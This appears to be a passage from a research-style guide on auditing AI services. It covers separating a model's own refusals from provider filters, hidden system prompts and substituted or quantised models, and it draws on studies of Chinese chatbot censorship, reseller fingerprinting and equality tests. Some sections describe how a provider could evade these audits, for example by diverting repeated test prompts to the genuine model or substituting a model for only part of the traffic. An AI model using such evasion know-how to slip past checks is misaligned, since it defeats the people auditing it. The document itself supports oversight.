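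Companies can change system prompts within minutes, but OpenAI also began replacing the model three days after releasing it. A problem that appears and disappears within a week could therefore come from either the prompt or the model. OpenAI promised to refine both its training and its system prompts.

### Instructions that an API adds

A run with no prompt is meant to show how the model behaves without added instructions, but the API may insert some of its own. Willison's date test suggested that GPT-5's API does. *Indicator System Prompt Transparency* (Future of Life Institute, 2025) records that xAI's public repository contains prefix prompts that xAI inserts for Grok models served through the API. Anthropic's published changes to its app prompt don't apply to its API, but that doesn't establish whether the API adds other instructions.

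Hidden text changes what the test measures. Let *h* be the text that the API inserts, *p* the prompt that the auditor adds, and *R* the rate of the behaviour. The auditor can measure

effect of the added prompt = *R*(*h* + *p*) − *R*(*h*),

but not *R* with no instructions at all. If *h* already contains a rule against advice on doses, adding the same rule in *p* may change nothing, and the auditor could mistake the rule's effect for the model's training. A report should therefore describe this run as having "no developer prompt" rather than "no prompt".

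An auditor can run the same model on a second host and compare refusal rates. If the rates differ, the hosts probably differ in their inserted text, filters or settings. If the rates are the same, the auditor still can't rule out text that both hosts insert.

### Testing whether two systems share a prompt

Sometimes an auditor needs to know only whether two systems have the same prompt, or whether one system's prompt has changed. *Black-Box Forensics for Conversational LLM Agents* (White, Jafari and Berg-Kirkpatrick, 2026) presents a way to test this from ordinary conversations, without seeing either prompt.

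The researchers wrote 20 system prompts and ran each on six models. A separate model chatted with each combination about 70 topics, mostly in customer support and negotiation. The researchers then trained a classifier to predict whether two conversations came from the same set-up. They tested it on five prompts excluded from its training data. Both conversations in each pair came from the same model, so the classifier couldn't use a difference in weights to tell them apart.

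The measure of success was the AUC, the chance that the classifier gives a higher score to a random matching pair than to a random non-matching one. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect classifier scores 1. With one conversation from each system, the AUC was 0.768, which is too low for a confident verdict. With 50 from each, it rose to 0.943, and at one setting the classifier recognised 76% of matching pairs and wrongly matched 7% of non-matching pairs.

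Small edits are harder to detect. In a related test, the researchers trained classifiers to tell an original prompt from an altered version of it. Accuracy was nearly 99% when the altered version was a short summary, but below 80% when it was a paraphrase or kept only the first and last sentences. In a consumer app, a change to a single paragraph of the prompt about song lyrics or drugs would probably not affect a conversation about refunds, so an auditor would have to choose topics that the suspected change affects.

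White and colleagues also tried the method on five airlines' chatbots in August 2026. After they disguised the airlines' names and flight details and removed the first turn, the AUC was 0.867, and it rose to 0.927 when they combined more text. The method can therefore tell real products apart, but the differences it detects may come from the airlines' models, tools or filters rather than their prompts.

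The same limit applies when an auditor compares an app with an API running the published prompt. A mismatch may mean the published text is incomplete or the weights differ. The method works better for monitoring one API over time, because a sudden mismatch with last month's conversations is a good reason to repeat the other tests.

### What a published prompt is good for

A prompt shows what the company wanted the model to do, but the model may not do it. *Making AI Safe Requires More Than Constraining Its Instructions* (Neumann, Sargeant and Singh, 2026) argues that regulators should therefore not treat prompts as the main evidence that a system is safe. The same instruction can have different effects depending on the model, the task, the phrasing and the length of the conversation. Even a clear-sounding instruction such as "be truthful" leaves open whether the model should cite sources,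 admit uncertainty or reject a false premise.

They also warn that companies could exploit a rule that focused on the prompt's wording. A company could publish a prompt that meets the regulator's criteria but train the model further to behave differently, which an inspector who read only the prompt would not notice.

This is a strong argument against certifying a product from its prompt, but not against disclosing the prompt. Neumann, Sargeant and Singh themselves say that published prompts can reveal design choices, show how a company responded to an incident and expose gaps between its promises and its practice. They want companies to document each version, the reasons for changes, who approved them and where each prompt applies. They also want prompts tested for unsafe answers and needless refusals, with the tests repeated after every update.

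Auditors trying to find the source of a behaviour can best use a system prompt by running experiments with it. These experiments require the complete text, including the blocks for tools, memory and search, and the dates when each version was in use. After the July 2025 incident, Willison urged xAI to update its public repository automatically whenever it deployed a new prompt. If xAI had already been doing this, outsiders could have tested the sentence it blamed for the incident while Grok was still using it.

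## Telling a filter's block from the model's refusal

An auditor can copy a system prompt into an API request but not a filter, which stays on the company's servers. The auditor has to infer the filter's presence from traces in the response. Error codes, fixed wording and disappearing text can point to a filter, but each also has other causes.

### Stop reasons and error codes

Every completed response from Anthropic's API carries a stop reason, a label that explains why the text ended. Anthropic's *Handle streaming refusals* distinguishes three kinds of non-answer:

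| What happened | What the API returns |
|---|---|
| A classifier intervened | The stop reason "refusal" |
| The input failed a validation or copyright check | Error 400 |
| The model declined | Ordinary text |

The stop reason "refusal" is easy to misread because it marks a filter's block, while a refusal written by the model looks like any other answer. Sample code in Anthropic's *Stop reasons* describes the block as "The model declined this request", whereas Inspect, an evaluation tool from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), records it as "content_filter". Two auditors could therefore classify the same block differently, so they should save the raw response as well as the tool's label.

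A block arrives with status code 200, which normally means that a web request succeeded, so a script that counts only errors will miss it. The response usually includes a policy area, such as "cyber" or "bio", and the number of tokens the model wrote. According to Anthropic, a block can come before any output or partway through, so a token count above zero shows that the model had started to write.

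Even this label can be ambiguous. Bricken, Murag and Grace (2026), in *Classifier fallback and billing for Claude Fable 5*, a guide on Anthropic's developer site, write that the model's own refusals also return the "refusal" label, which contradicts the table above. The policy area can also be blank, because some blocks don't fit any named area. An auditor can fairly safely count a response with a named policy area as a block, but should count those without one separately.

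Empty and broken-off responses are weaker evidence of a filter's block. Anthropic's *Stop reasons and fallback* describes cases, typically after Claude has used a tool, in which Claude returns no text and the stop reason is the one for a normally completed answer. A response that ends mid-sentence may only have reached the length limit the auditor set, which has its own stop reason.

Error 400 is harder to interpret because servers return it for any request they reject as invalid, including one with a formatting mistake. An error can also depend on the sender's history, as with OpenAI's risk threshold for GPT-5.

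*Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models* (Ko, 2026) tested 17 models with ten questions about Taiwan's status, in Chinese and English. Alibaba's Qwen3 Max returned error 400 for several of them, including "Is Taiwan a country?" and "When is Taiwan's National Day?". It answered others with the Chinese government's position. Ko, a member of Taiwan's parliament, concluded that the errors came from a filter that stopped the questions before they reached the model.

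This is plausible, because a language model produces only text and can't set a status code. Other software must have returned the error, though not necessarily Alibaba's. Ko sent every request through OpenRouter, a broker, and acknowledges that OpenRouter may apply its own filter. Alibaba is the more likely source, because its own chatbot had returned the same code for blocked questions eleven months earlier (Ablove, Chandrashekaran and colleagues, 2026, *Characterizing the Implementation of Censorship Policies in Chinese LLM Services*).

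Qwen3 Max scored 0 out of 10 in both languages on Ko's benchmark, which counts errors and pro-Beijing answers alike as failures. The score therefore describes the endpoint rather than the model.

### What five Chinese chatbots sent to the browser

Ablove and colleagues studied Baidu-Chat, DeepSeek, ByteDance's Doubao, Moonshot AI's Kimi and Alibaba's Qwen, all with web search turned on. With three experts on information controls in China, they compiled 80 questions that might trigger censorship, each in English, Simplified Chinese and Traditional Chinese. They asked every chatbot each of the 240 versions five times between March 9 and 16, 2025, for a total of 6,000 tests.

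In each test, a script opened a new chat, typed the question at a human pace and saved what the page displayed. The researchers also recorded and decrypted the traffic between their own browser and the company's server. Chatbots send an answer in small pieces as the model writes it, so the recording kept any text that the page later removed. For example, when the script asked Qwen "Who is the leader of China?", the server sent an answer naming Xi Jinping, but the page ended up with only a content warning because an output filter had withdrawn the model's answer.

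Three of the chatbots labelled blocks in their traffic. DeepSeek and Kimi ended a blocked response with a content-filter code, and Qwen returned an error that specified whether the input or the output was blocked. Doubao and Baidu-Chat sent no explicit error, so the researchers inferred blocks from a combination of signs, such as a fixed sentence together with a pop-up that suggested changing the subject. Their results for these two are less certain. In some cases they classed as input blocks on Doubao, the words "Completed thinking" appeared before the fixed sentence, so some processing may already have taken place.

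The researchers found blocks at three stages: when the question arrived, around the web search, and while the answer was being sent to the user. The percentages below are rounded, and the split between DeepSeek's input and search blocks is an estimate from the published counts.

| Service | Questions blocked at least once, out of 240 | Share of blocks at input | Share around search | Share at output |
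|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baidu-Chat | 186 | Under 1% | 21% | 79% |
| Kimi | 117 | 16% | 32% | 53% |
| DeepSeek | 88 | 35% | 3% | 62% |
| Qwen | 62 | 74% | 0% | 26% |
| Doubao | 14 | 89% | 0% | 11% |

(The paper's text describes DeepSeek's 143 output blocks as input blocks, but its percentages show that they were output blocks.)

The input blocks were far more consistent than the output blocks. When DeepSeek, Qwen, Kimi or Doubao blocked a question at input, it did so in all five runs. All four blocked "What happened in Tiananmen Square in 1989?" in both Chinese scripts. Counting each service and language version separately, 349 questions had an output block in at least one run, but only 29 had one in every run. This makes sense because an input filter checks the same question each time, while an output filter checks a new answer. The exceptions fit this explanation too. DeepSeek blocked its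 answers about China's leader in at least four of five runs in each language, presumably because almost any answer names Xi.

Repeating a question is therefore a useful test, since it takes little effort and needs no access to the traffic. If an app gives no answer in all five of five attempts, an input filter becomes more likely. If it answers sometimes, the auditor can largely rule out a fixed input filter, but not an output filter or a refusal by the model. The researchers also collected 57 short refusals written by the models themselves. The questions that produced these refusals did so in only about three out of five runs.

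Kimi stopped 121 responses after it had retrieved search results but before the user received any of the answer. The search results could have triggered these stops. An auditor watching only the screen would probably miss that possibility, because to the user a stop at this stage looks like an objection to the question.

Search may also have affected the answers. Among questions that weren't blocked at input, DeepSeek answered 88% when it skipped the search and 22% when it completed one. The web pages might have introduced material that the output filter then caught. But DeepSeek itself determined when to search, and may have done so more often for sensitive questions.

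### When the screen misleads

Text that appears and then vanishes is good evidence of an output filter, since a model can't delete what it has already sent. The text left on the screen is less reliable evidence. DeepSeek's input blocks came with no warning or pop-up, so users couldn't tell them from refusals by the model. Doubao sometimes broke off an answer and added "Sorry, I can't answer your question", which looked like a refusal by the model, and only the pop-up suggested that a filter was responsible.

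Baidu-Chat's server sent complete answers, but the page sometimes displayed only a word or two, which could look like a slow connection or a very short answer. The researchers ruled out a slow browser because the same questions kept producing the fault.

A warning can also appear without a block. Qwen sometimes showed a pop-up about sensitive content but left the whole answer on the page. An auditor who counted every pop-up as a block would have overstated how often Qwen withheld answers.

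When the traffic contains the withdrawn text, the auditor can check whether the model was refusing. On DeepSeek and Qwen, the withdrawn answers were on average nearly as long as complete ones, so the auditor could read most of what the model had written. The auditor can then include output-blocked prompts when calculating the model's refusal rate, but input-blocked prompts are still missing from it.

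A difference between languages isn't a reliable sign of training either. Qwen's input filter blocked two of three questions about disputed sovereignty in English, but the same questions usually got full answers in Chinese. Ko found that DeepSeek Chat passed five of ten Taiwan questions in Chinese and one in English, and suggested that the company may have trained it to promote Beijing's position abroad. An auditor would have to check whether filters or system prompts also differed by language before accepting that explanation.

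Ablove and colleagues' figures describe these chatbots in March 2025, and all five have changed since. The researchers also tested from Singapore, South Korea and Taiwan and found that the filters worked the same way in each place, but they didn't test from mainland China.

### Stock phrases that come from training

Identical wording across many prompts suggests a filter, since a model usually words each refusal differently. AI Forensics relied partly on repeated wording when it examined Copilot's election answers, and the page code supported its conclusion. An auditor shouldn't rely on wording alone, as the DeepSeek case shows.

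In 36 of Ablove and colleagues' tests, DeepSeek replied "I am sorry, I cannot answer that question" and then described itself as an assistant designed to be helpful and harmless. The researchers attributed these refusals to the model, even though the wording never varied, because the traffic contained no filter code and the responses had finished normally.

Public weights provide a stronger check. In *R1dacted*, Naseh, Chaudhari and colleagues (2025) studied the downloadable version of DeepSeek-R1 and found the same refusal, word for word, without DeepSeek's chat service around the model. The chatbot that Ablove and colleagues tested ran DeepSeek-V3, which has different weights, but the result does show that a model can learn to produce a refusal that looks exactly like a filter's message.

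To collect prompts that R1 censors, Naseh and colleagues began with an archive of articles that had disappeared from the Chinese internet and sorted their subjects into 96 categories. They gathered related questions from Reddit and Twitter and had GPT-4o write more. They discarded any question that at least one of three other models flagged as unsafe, so that general safety training wouldn't explain the result. They then kept only the questions that R1 censored, which left about 10,030 in English.

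In these censored responses, R1's reasoning section was empty. R1 gave a stock answer favourable to China in 97.3% of them and refused in the other 2.7%. The stock answers came from the model's weights, but an outside auditor could easily mistake an official-sounding paragraph with no reasoning before it for a filter's replacement text.

High consistency can also come from training. In a separate test, GPT-4.1 wrote 30 new questions for each of the 96 categories, and R1 censored all 30 in 66 categories. These were different questions rather than repeats of one, but an auditor who saw only the non-answers could mistake the pattern for the effect of a word list. R1 showed no censorship when the researchers asked it to summarise or translate articles on the same subjects. That result fits training better, because a simple word list would have reacted to the names in the articles.

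DeepSeek-V3 gave stock answers to 12.92% of the 10,030 prompts Naseh and colleagues sent it, and refused 0.48%. The researchers had selected the prompts for R1's reaction to them, so these aren't general censorship rates for V3. They also ran V3 through Microsoft's Azure, which has its own filter. That filter screens for harmful content and wouldn't generate praise for Chinese government policy, so V3's stock answers almost certainly came from its weights.

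### Comparing a service with its public weights

If a model's weights are public, an auditor can send the same prompts to the company's service and to a copy running on their own computers. If the copy also declines, the weights alone are enough to cause the refusal, though the service may also have a filter. If only the service declines, the cause is probably something outside the weights, provided that both run the same version with the same settings.

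Run locally, Alibaba's QwQ-32B clearly refused only 13 of the 10,030 prompts that Naseh and colleagues tested. The researchers found the same model much stricter on Alibaba's website, though they don't give a rate. If the weights are the same, the difference can't come from QwQ's training, but it could come from either a system prompt or a filter. Traffic recordings like those Ablove and colleagues made could help to separate the two.

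The auditor has to download the right model. DeepSeek also released six smaller models under the R1 name, which it made by training existing models on examples from R1. These censored no more than 0.30% of the prompts. An auditor who compared one of them with DeepSeek's full R1 service might see near-total censorship in the service and almost none in the smaller model, and wrongly conclude that a filter caused the difference.

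### Reasoning that doesn't match the answer

If a model's reasoning discusses a subject that its answer avoids, a filter may have altered the answer. Qiu, Zhou and Ferrara looked for such cases in R1 in *Information Suppression in Large Language Models* (2025). They took 646 topics from the same archive of censored articles and used DeepSeek's own API to ask R1, in Chinese, to comment on each one.

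| Result | Prompts |
|---|---|
| Error 400 with the message "Content Exists Risk" | 4 |
| Empty response | 8 |
| Reasoning on the topic, but none of the topic's keywords in the answer | 72 |
| Some of the topic's keywords in the answer | 562 |

The four errors are clear evidence of a filter, because the message gives the content as the reason. The eight empty responses probably came from a filter too, but a model can also end its turn without writing anything.

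The 72 answers without keywords are much harder to explain. A filter could have replaced the original answers, but R1 could also have learned to reason about a subject and then avoid it. Some may be poor answers, since the researchers set a high temperature of 1.3. They tried 20 uncensored topics, such as global warming and the Suez Canal blockage, and found no such answers. But even if uncensored topics produced them just as often, a sample of 20 would contain none about 9% of the time.

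Qiu and colleagues also tried to reconstruct what R1 would have written without suppression. They gave R1's reasoning to DeepSeek-V3 as a new prompt and treated V3's response as the "expected" answer. V3's answers contained words such as "government", "law" and "transparency" more often than R1's did. But V3 has different weights, received a different prompt and has its own censorship from training. The comparison therefore shows that two models wrote different answers, but not whether anything altered R1's answer after R1 wrote it.

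The study therefore can't separate training from filtering, and the researchers leave the question open. An auditor could test it by running the same 646 prompts on the downloadable R1 weights at the same temperature. If about 72 off-topic answers appeared again, no filter would be needed to explain them. If they almost disappeared, DeepSeek's service would be the likely cause.

The rate of outright non-answers was far lower than in Naseh and colleagues' study. Different definitions probably explain part of the gap. A stock answer about Taiwan would contain the word "Taiwan" and so pass the keyword test, but Naseh and colleagues would have counted it as censored. They had also kept only the prompts that R1 censored. Qiu and colleagues suggest that the rates differ because the earlier study used R1's smaller versions, which may have had stricter moderation. That can't be the reason, since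 Naseh and colleagues found almost no censorship in the smaller versions and a great deal in the full R1.

### Changing the filter

Some companies, such as Microsoft on Azure, let customers adjust the filter, so an auditor can test more directly by sending the same prompts at two settings and comparing the results.

Take the earlier example in which a filter blocked 500 of 1,000 prompts, the model refused 100 and it answered 400. Suppose the auditor lowers the filter and it now blocks only 100, with these results:

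| Filter setting | Blocked | Refused | Answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 500 | 100 | 400 |
| Lowered | 100 | 340 | 560 |

The model refused 240 (60%) of the 400 prompts that newly reached it, compared with 20% of the prompts that passed the standard filter. The standard filter had therefore been blocking many prompts that the model would have refused anyway. The new results narrow the possible range for the model's refusal rate on the full set from 10–60% under the standard filter to 34–44%.

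The auditor has to compare the labels as well as the totals, because the number of non-answers would have stayed at 600 if the model had refused all 400 prompts the filter no longer blocked. A setting may also control only one of several filters, so lowering Azure's content filter may leave its jailbreak detector running.

Comparing a model that has filters with one that doesn't can also help tell a block from a refusal. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5*, Fable 5 has safety classifiers that can decline requests and Mythos 5 doesn't. Someone with access to both could send them the same prompts, but would need to know that the models share weights before attributing the whole difference in their responses to the classifiers.

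Vetted customers sometimes get a lighter filter on the same model. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5* describes a verification programme that lets organisations doing defensive security work use Opus 5 with fewer cyber restrictions. If such an organisation got an answer and an ordinary account got a block for the same request, the classifier would almost certainly be the cause. But Anthropic also considers an account's history of trust when deciding what to block, so even two ordinary accounts may face different filters.

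### When a block leads to an answer

When a filter flags a request in Anthropic's apps, another model may answer it instead. The rules vary by model and subject. Opus 5 passes some cybersecurity requests to Opus 4.8, and Opus 5.5 passes some biology requests to Opus 5. Opus 5 doesn't pass its own flagged biology requests to another model. If a user asks a model to reveal its internal reasoning, the filter blocks the request and no other model answers it.

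When a flag makes the app switch from Opus 5 to Opus 4.8, the app displays a notice and labels the answer with the name of the model that wrote it. An auditor who saves only the text would attribute Opus 4.8's answer or refusal to Opus 5. Turning off automatic switching avoids this, because the app then pauses the conversation after a flag.

On the API, two models can write parts of the same answer. Anthropic explains that when a classifier stops a streamed response partway through, a fallback model can continue from the partial text. Without streaming, the API drops the partial text and the fallback model starts again. An auditor can therefore change the answer by turning streaming on or off, even with the same prompt, requested model and classifier.

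A marker shows where one model took over from the other, but it isn't always present. After a fallback, the API may send later turns of that conversation straight to the second model for about an hour. These turns have no marker because no classifier stopped them, but the usage record still lists each model that ran. The usage record is also the safer source for older data, since Bricken and colleagues wrote in June 2026 that streamed responses carried no marker if the block came before any text. According to Anthropic's later documentation, such responses do carry one.

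Partial answers are harder to trace. A model can learn to explain a dangerous subject in general terms and leave out the details, and a filter can cut the details from a full answer. The user may see much the same text either way. The hidden safeguard that Anthropic briefly used on Fable 5 would have been especially hard to detect, because it weakened answers without producing a refusal or a visible block. A judge who can choose only between "answered" and "refused" will probably count all of these as answers. A "partly answered" label would record them but wouldn't identify the source.

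The line is also less clear when a filter depends on the model's internals. Most filters read text, but a company can train a classifier to read activations, the numbers that a model computes while it processes text. Such a classifier is still a deployment layer, because the company can remove it without changing the weights. Unlike with a word list, though, the company can't simply move it to another model, whose activations would mean something different. Retraining the model may also change how the classifier behaves, so one update could alter both refusals and blocks.

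## Checking which model is answering

An auditor has to know which model wrote the answers before attributing a behaviour to it. The name in the app or API request is weak evidence, because a company can run several checkpoints under one name and replace them without telling anyone. Asking the model what it is doesn't help much either, since a system prompt can instruct it to give any answer.

### What can change under one name

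Steel and colleagues' free ChatGPT account mostly received a smaller model than the one they tested through the API, probably because of a router. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) suggests that some providers might also switch to lighter models at busy times, but it doesn't document a case.

An endpoint can also change over time, as GPT-5's did when its behaviour in conversations about delusions reversed within two months. Many APIs offer dated version names that imply a fixed checkpoint, but users ordinarily cannot check that the company keeps serving that checkpoint.

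Compression is harder to notice. Companies often store each weight as a 16-bit number, and they can save memory and money by rounding the weights to 8 or 4 bits (quantisation). A 4-bit number has only 16 possible values, so the rounded model gives slightly different probabilities. It may then refuse a borderline request that the original would have answered, or answer one that the original would have refused.

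An auditor who uses a broker has to trust a second company. A dishonest broker could send requests for an expensive model to a cheaper one and keep the difference in price.

### Comparing an endpoint with public weights

The check is easiest when anyone can download the weights, because the auditor can run the genuine model and compare its output with the endpoint's. *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2025) turns this comparison into a statistical test. The auditor collects several completions of each prompt from the endpoint and the same number from the genuine weights, using the same settings. The test then estimates how likely it is that both sets came from the same distribution. Comparing benchmark scores would miss many differences, since two models can choose the same best answer and still write differently.

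The researchers measure the difference with the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD):

MMD = average *k*(reference, reference) + average *k*(endpoint, endpoint) − 2 × average *k*(reference, endpoint)

Here *k* is the kernel, a function that scores how alike two completions are. The kernel that worked best counts the positions where two completions of the same prompt have the same token. If the endpoint runs the reference model, its completions resemble the reference ones as much as they resemble each other, and the MMD is zero. If it runs something else, completions tend to resemble their own group more than the other, and the MMD is positive.

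Suppose the prompt asks for a three-word description of the sea. The auditor collects two completions from each source, and *k* is the share of positions that match.

| Source | Completions | Match within the source |
|---|---|---|
| Reference weights | "cold grey water", "cold blue water" | 2/3 |
| Endpoint | "vast blue water", "vast blue depths" | 2/3 |

There are four ways to pair a reference completion with an endpoint one. These pairs match in 1, 0, 2 and 1 of the three positions, an average of 1/3. The estimate is therefore

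2/3 + 2/3 − 2 × 1/3 = 2/3.

To find out whether 2/3 is large, the auditor shuffles the labels and calculates the MMD again. Four completions can form two pairs in three ways. The real grouping gives 2/3, and the other two both give −1/3. (An estimate can be negative by chance, although the true MMD can't.) Chance alone would give the real grouping the highest value one time in three, so this sample is far too small to support a conclusion.

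Gao and colleagues tested the method on models they had altered themselves. They prompted the models with 25 fragments of Wikipedia articles and compared completions of up to 50 tokens. With about ten completions per prompt, the test had a median power of 77.4% against compression and watermarking (adding a hidden statistical pattern that identifies text as machine-written). Power is the chance of detecting a real change, here at a false-alarm rate of 5%.

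Results varied widely around the median. Many APIs return text rather than tokens, so the auditor has to compare characters, which makes the test weaker. With characters, the test always detected a 4-bit copy of Llama 3.1 8B, one of Meta's public models, but it detected an 8-bit copy only 7% of the time, barely above the false-alarm rate. It always detected a swap for a model from another family, and detected a swap for a larger Llama 3.1 model 75% of the time.

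In summer 2024, the researchers applied the test to 31 commercial endpoints for four Llama models, run by nine companies. An endpoint failed only if it differed from both the full-precision weights and a 16-bit version. Eleven failed, including all four of Perplexity's and three of Amazon's four, while all endpoints from Azure, Deepinfra and Together AI passed. The paper discloses that Liang is a co-founder of Together AI. These results apply only to that summer, because any of the companies could have changed its service since then.

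A failed test shows that the outputs differ, but it doesn't identify the cause. Perplexity's completions were less varied than the reference completions, which could be due to a different model or to a lower temperature than the researchers requested. Passing the test doesn't prove that the weights are unaltered, since Together AI's endpoints passed even though the company had disclosed that it used quantisation.

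### Providers who try to avoid detection

Gao and colleagues' test sends each prompt about ten times. A dishonest provider could notice the repetition and send those requests to the genuine model, or substitute a cheaper model for only some of its traffic. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (Zhu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) presents a test that is harder to spot because it sends each prompt once and the prompts can be ordinary user questions.

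The auditor does the repeated sampling locally, generating 100 responses to each prompt from the genuine weights. Every response gets a score based on how predictable its tokens are under the genuine model. Each token is ranked by how likely the model was to produce it at that point, with rank 1 for the most likely, and the score is the average logarithm of these ranks. A response made up entirely of top-ranked tokens scores zero, and less likely tokens raise the score.

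The auditor then finds where the endpoint's response falls among the *m* local ones:

*r* = (local responses with a lower score + *U* × local responses with the same score) / *m*,

where *U* is a random number between 0 and 1 that breaks ties. If 62 of 100 local responses score lower, 4 score the same and *U* is 0.5, then *r* = 0.64. If the endpoint runs the genuine model, the values of *r* from many prompts spread evenly between 0 and 1. If it runs a substitute that often picks words the genuine model finds unlikely, they bunch near 1. To measure the unevenness over *n* prompts, the researchers sort the values from smallest to largest and calculate

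ω² = 1/(12*n*) + Σ [(2*i* − 1)/(2*n*) − *r*₍ᵢ₎]²,

where *r*₍ᵢ₎ is the *i*-th smallest value. A large ω² counts against the endpoint.

Zhu and colleagues gave both tests 100 queries and replaced anywhere from none to all of the responses with those of a compressed copy. The table shows each test's power, averaged over that range.

| Model and compression | Rank test | MMD test |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B, 4-bit | 0.392 | 0.214 |
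| Llama 3.2 3B, 4-bit | 0.642 | 0.625 |
| Mistral 7B, 4-bit | 0.586 | 0.500 |
| Gemma 2 9B, 8-bit | 0.049 | 0.043 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, 8-bit | 0.132 | 0.158 |
| Mistral 7B, 8-bit | 0.049 | 0.090 |

The rank test did better on 4-bit copies, though only slightly for Llama. Neither test could reliably detect 8-bit copies, so a provider could probably serve one without either test revealing it.

The rank test was also less easily misled by formatting. On Hugging Face's service for Mistral 7B, the MMD test found a difference every time because the service left out a space at the start of each response. When the researchers restored the space, the MMD test's detection rate fell to 21%, close to the rank test's 19%.

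Both tests also react to changes outside the weights. When Zhu and colleagues added a hidden jailbreak prompt without changing the model, the rank test's average power was between 0.86 and 0.90, higher than for any of the compressed copies. An auditor who gets a positive result still has to work out whether the provider changed the weights or the prompt.

Zhu and colleagues didn't try the test against a provider who knows how it works. Such a provider could use the genuine model for the prompts most likely to produce unusual ranks. The test also needs a local copy of the weights, which rules out closed models.

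### Brokers that sell closed models

An auditor can't download GPT-5 or Claude, but can compare a reseller's endpoint with the developer's own API. *Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) investigated unofficial resellers, which offer closed models at lower prices or in countries where the developers don't sell them. It found 17 such services in the code behind 187 research papers. A refusal rate reported in one of those papers may come from a different model than the one the paper names.

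The researchers tested eight models on each of three services with LLMmap, a tool that sends a fixed set of questions and finds which model in its database gives the most similar answers. Eleven of the 24 endpoints matched the wrong model. On two of the services, "GPT-5" most resembled GLM-4-9B, a much smaller model with public weights.

Some of these mismatches are weaker evidence of fraud than others. In at least four of the 11, LLMmap identified a larger or newer model than the one advertised, such as GPT-4o in place of GPT-4o-mini. A reseller has no obvious reason to make that swap, so LLMmap may have been wrong. Zhang and colleagues measured a false-alarm rate of 3% on endpoints they had set up themselves, but *KBF* (Fang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) later reported false alarms on 5 of 16 genuine endpoints.

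A match with the advertised model can be misleading too. The "Gemini 2.5 Flash" offered by each of the three services matched Google's model, but accuracy on a medical exam averaged about 37% across the services, compared with 84% through Google's API. The resellers may have added a prompt or changed the settings, or the tool may have missed a substitution.

Fang and colleagues developed a fingerprint that works under different system prompts. They ask the official model to list obscure numerical facts, then keep the questions about them that it answers the same way under several prompts and settings. The answers need not be correct, because one model may give the same wrong height for a minor mountain every time while another gives a different figure.

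The auditor next asks the official model these questions again to measure how often it contradicts itself. Claude Sonnet 4.6 contradicted itself on 1.3% of 224 questions. To allow for chance, the researchers use the upper 99% confidence bound on that rate, about 4.4%. One broker's "Sonnet 4.6" disagreed with the official answers 13.4% of the time, far more than chance would explain if the true rate were 4.4%. Another broker's version disagreed 5.4% of the time, which was too close to the bound to flag.

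Across 16 endpoints, the method detected all 155 substitutions of a model in the same price tier or a cheaper one, with no false alarms. The researchers then compared it with other tests on endpoints with different role instructions, temperatures and search material:

| Method | False alarms on 30 genuine endpoints | Substitutions found out of 60 |
|---|---|---|
| Fang and colleagues' factual questions | 0 | 60 |
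| MMD test | 29 | 60 |
| LLMmap | 19 | 46 |

The MMD test flagged almost every endpoint, genuine or not, because its reference completions came from a different set-up. An auditor who used it to compare an app with an API would probably find a difference even if both ran the same weights.

Fang and colleagues checked 28 endpoints on six broker platforms and flagged seven, two of them close to the threshold. Six of the seven were for Claude models. On one platform, the answers from "Claude Opus 4.6" differed from the official ones 47.9% of the time. Seven platforms sold both Claude models at two prices, and the average disagreement was about 16% at the lower price and 5–8% at the higher one. This suggests deliberate substitution more than accident but doesn't prove it. A broker could also avoid detection by diverting only a small share of requests. In simulations, two rounds of questions detected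 a cheap substitute 95% of the time only when it answered at least 15% to 34% of requests, depending on the models.

An auditor could try the same questions on a consumer app, with web search turned off, to see whether it shares a model with the API. If the answers clearly differ, the auditor would have good reason not to attribute differences in their behaviour to filters. Matching answers would be weaker evidence that the model is the same, because a version with extra refusal training would probably answer these factual questions the same way.

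### Comparing an endpoint with its own past

An auditor who suspects the developer, rather than a broker, of changing the model may have no trusted copy to compare against, but can still compare the endpoint's current answers with its earlier ones. *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) is an early example of this approach, comparing the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4. The share of 100 sensitive questions that GPT-4 answered directly fell from 21% to 5%, and the share of opinion-survey questions it answered fell from 98% to 22%.

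GPT-4's accuracy at telling prime numbers from composite ones fell from 84% in March to 51% in June. The drop is misleading as a sign of lost ability, because half the test numbers were prime and the June version scored about 50% by calling nearly every number composite. On a coding test, the share of programs that ran as delivered fell from 52% to 10%, mainly because the June version wrapped its code in formatting marks. With the extra text removed, 70% of its programs passed, compared with 52% in March.

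OpenAI offered the two versions as dated snapshots, so the study measured differences between releases rather than an unannounced change to a model under one name. Chen and colleagues suggested GPT-4 had probably gained "a stronger safety layer", but their results can't show whether the new refusals came from training or from something outside the model's weights.

To catch unannounced changes, auditors have to repeat the same test on a schedule. In *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues*, Dai, Lurie and colleagues (2025) asked models to repeat 3,121 Wikipedia pages on 421 topics about every two weeks. Between August 18 and September 1, 2025, GPT-4.1's refusal rate on pages about Israel's global image rose from 20% to 60%. In early September, GPT-5's refusal rate on pages about abortion rose from 0% to 20%. OpenAI had announced neither change.

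These percentages come from few pages. The rise for GPT-5 came from two, "History of abortion" and "Medical abortion". Each topic started with ten pages, so the rise for Israel was probably about four pages. Length was also a problem, because GPT-4.1 gave it as a reason in about 70% of its refusals, even though it repeated many longer pages in full.

Dai and colleagues ran some of the abortion pages through GPT-4.1 another 100 times each. The model refused "History of abortion" every time and never refused an unrelated page about skilled workers. It also refused "Anti-abortion movements" 75 times, although it had not refused that page in the regular monitoring. The repeats show that the refusals were consistent by then. There were no similar repeats from August, so it is less certain how rare refusals had been before.

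The researchers also tracked OpenAI's moderation tool for developers. It didn't flag more pages about Israel when GPT-4.1's refusals rose, so a change in the tool can't explain the rise. GPT-5's new refusals on abortion were written explanations that mentioned "detailed medical instructions or dosages", which suggests the model wrote them. Training or a hidden system prompt could have caused the change.

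### What token probabilities add

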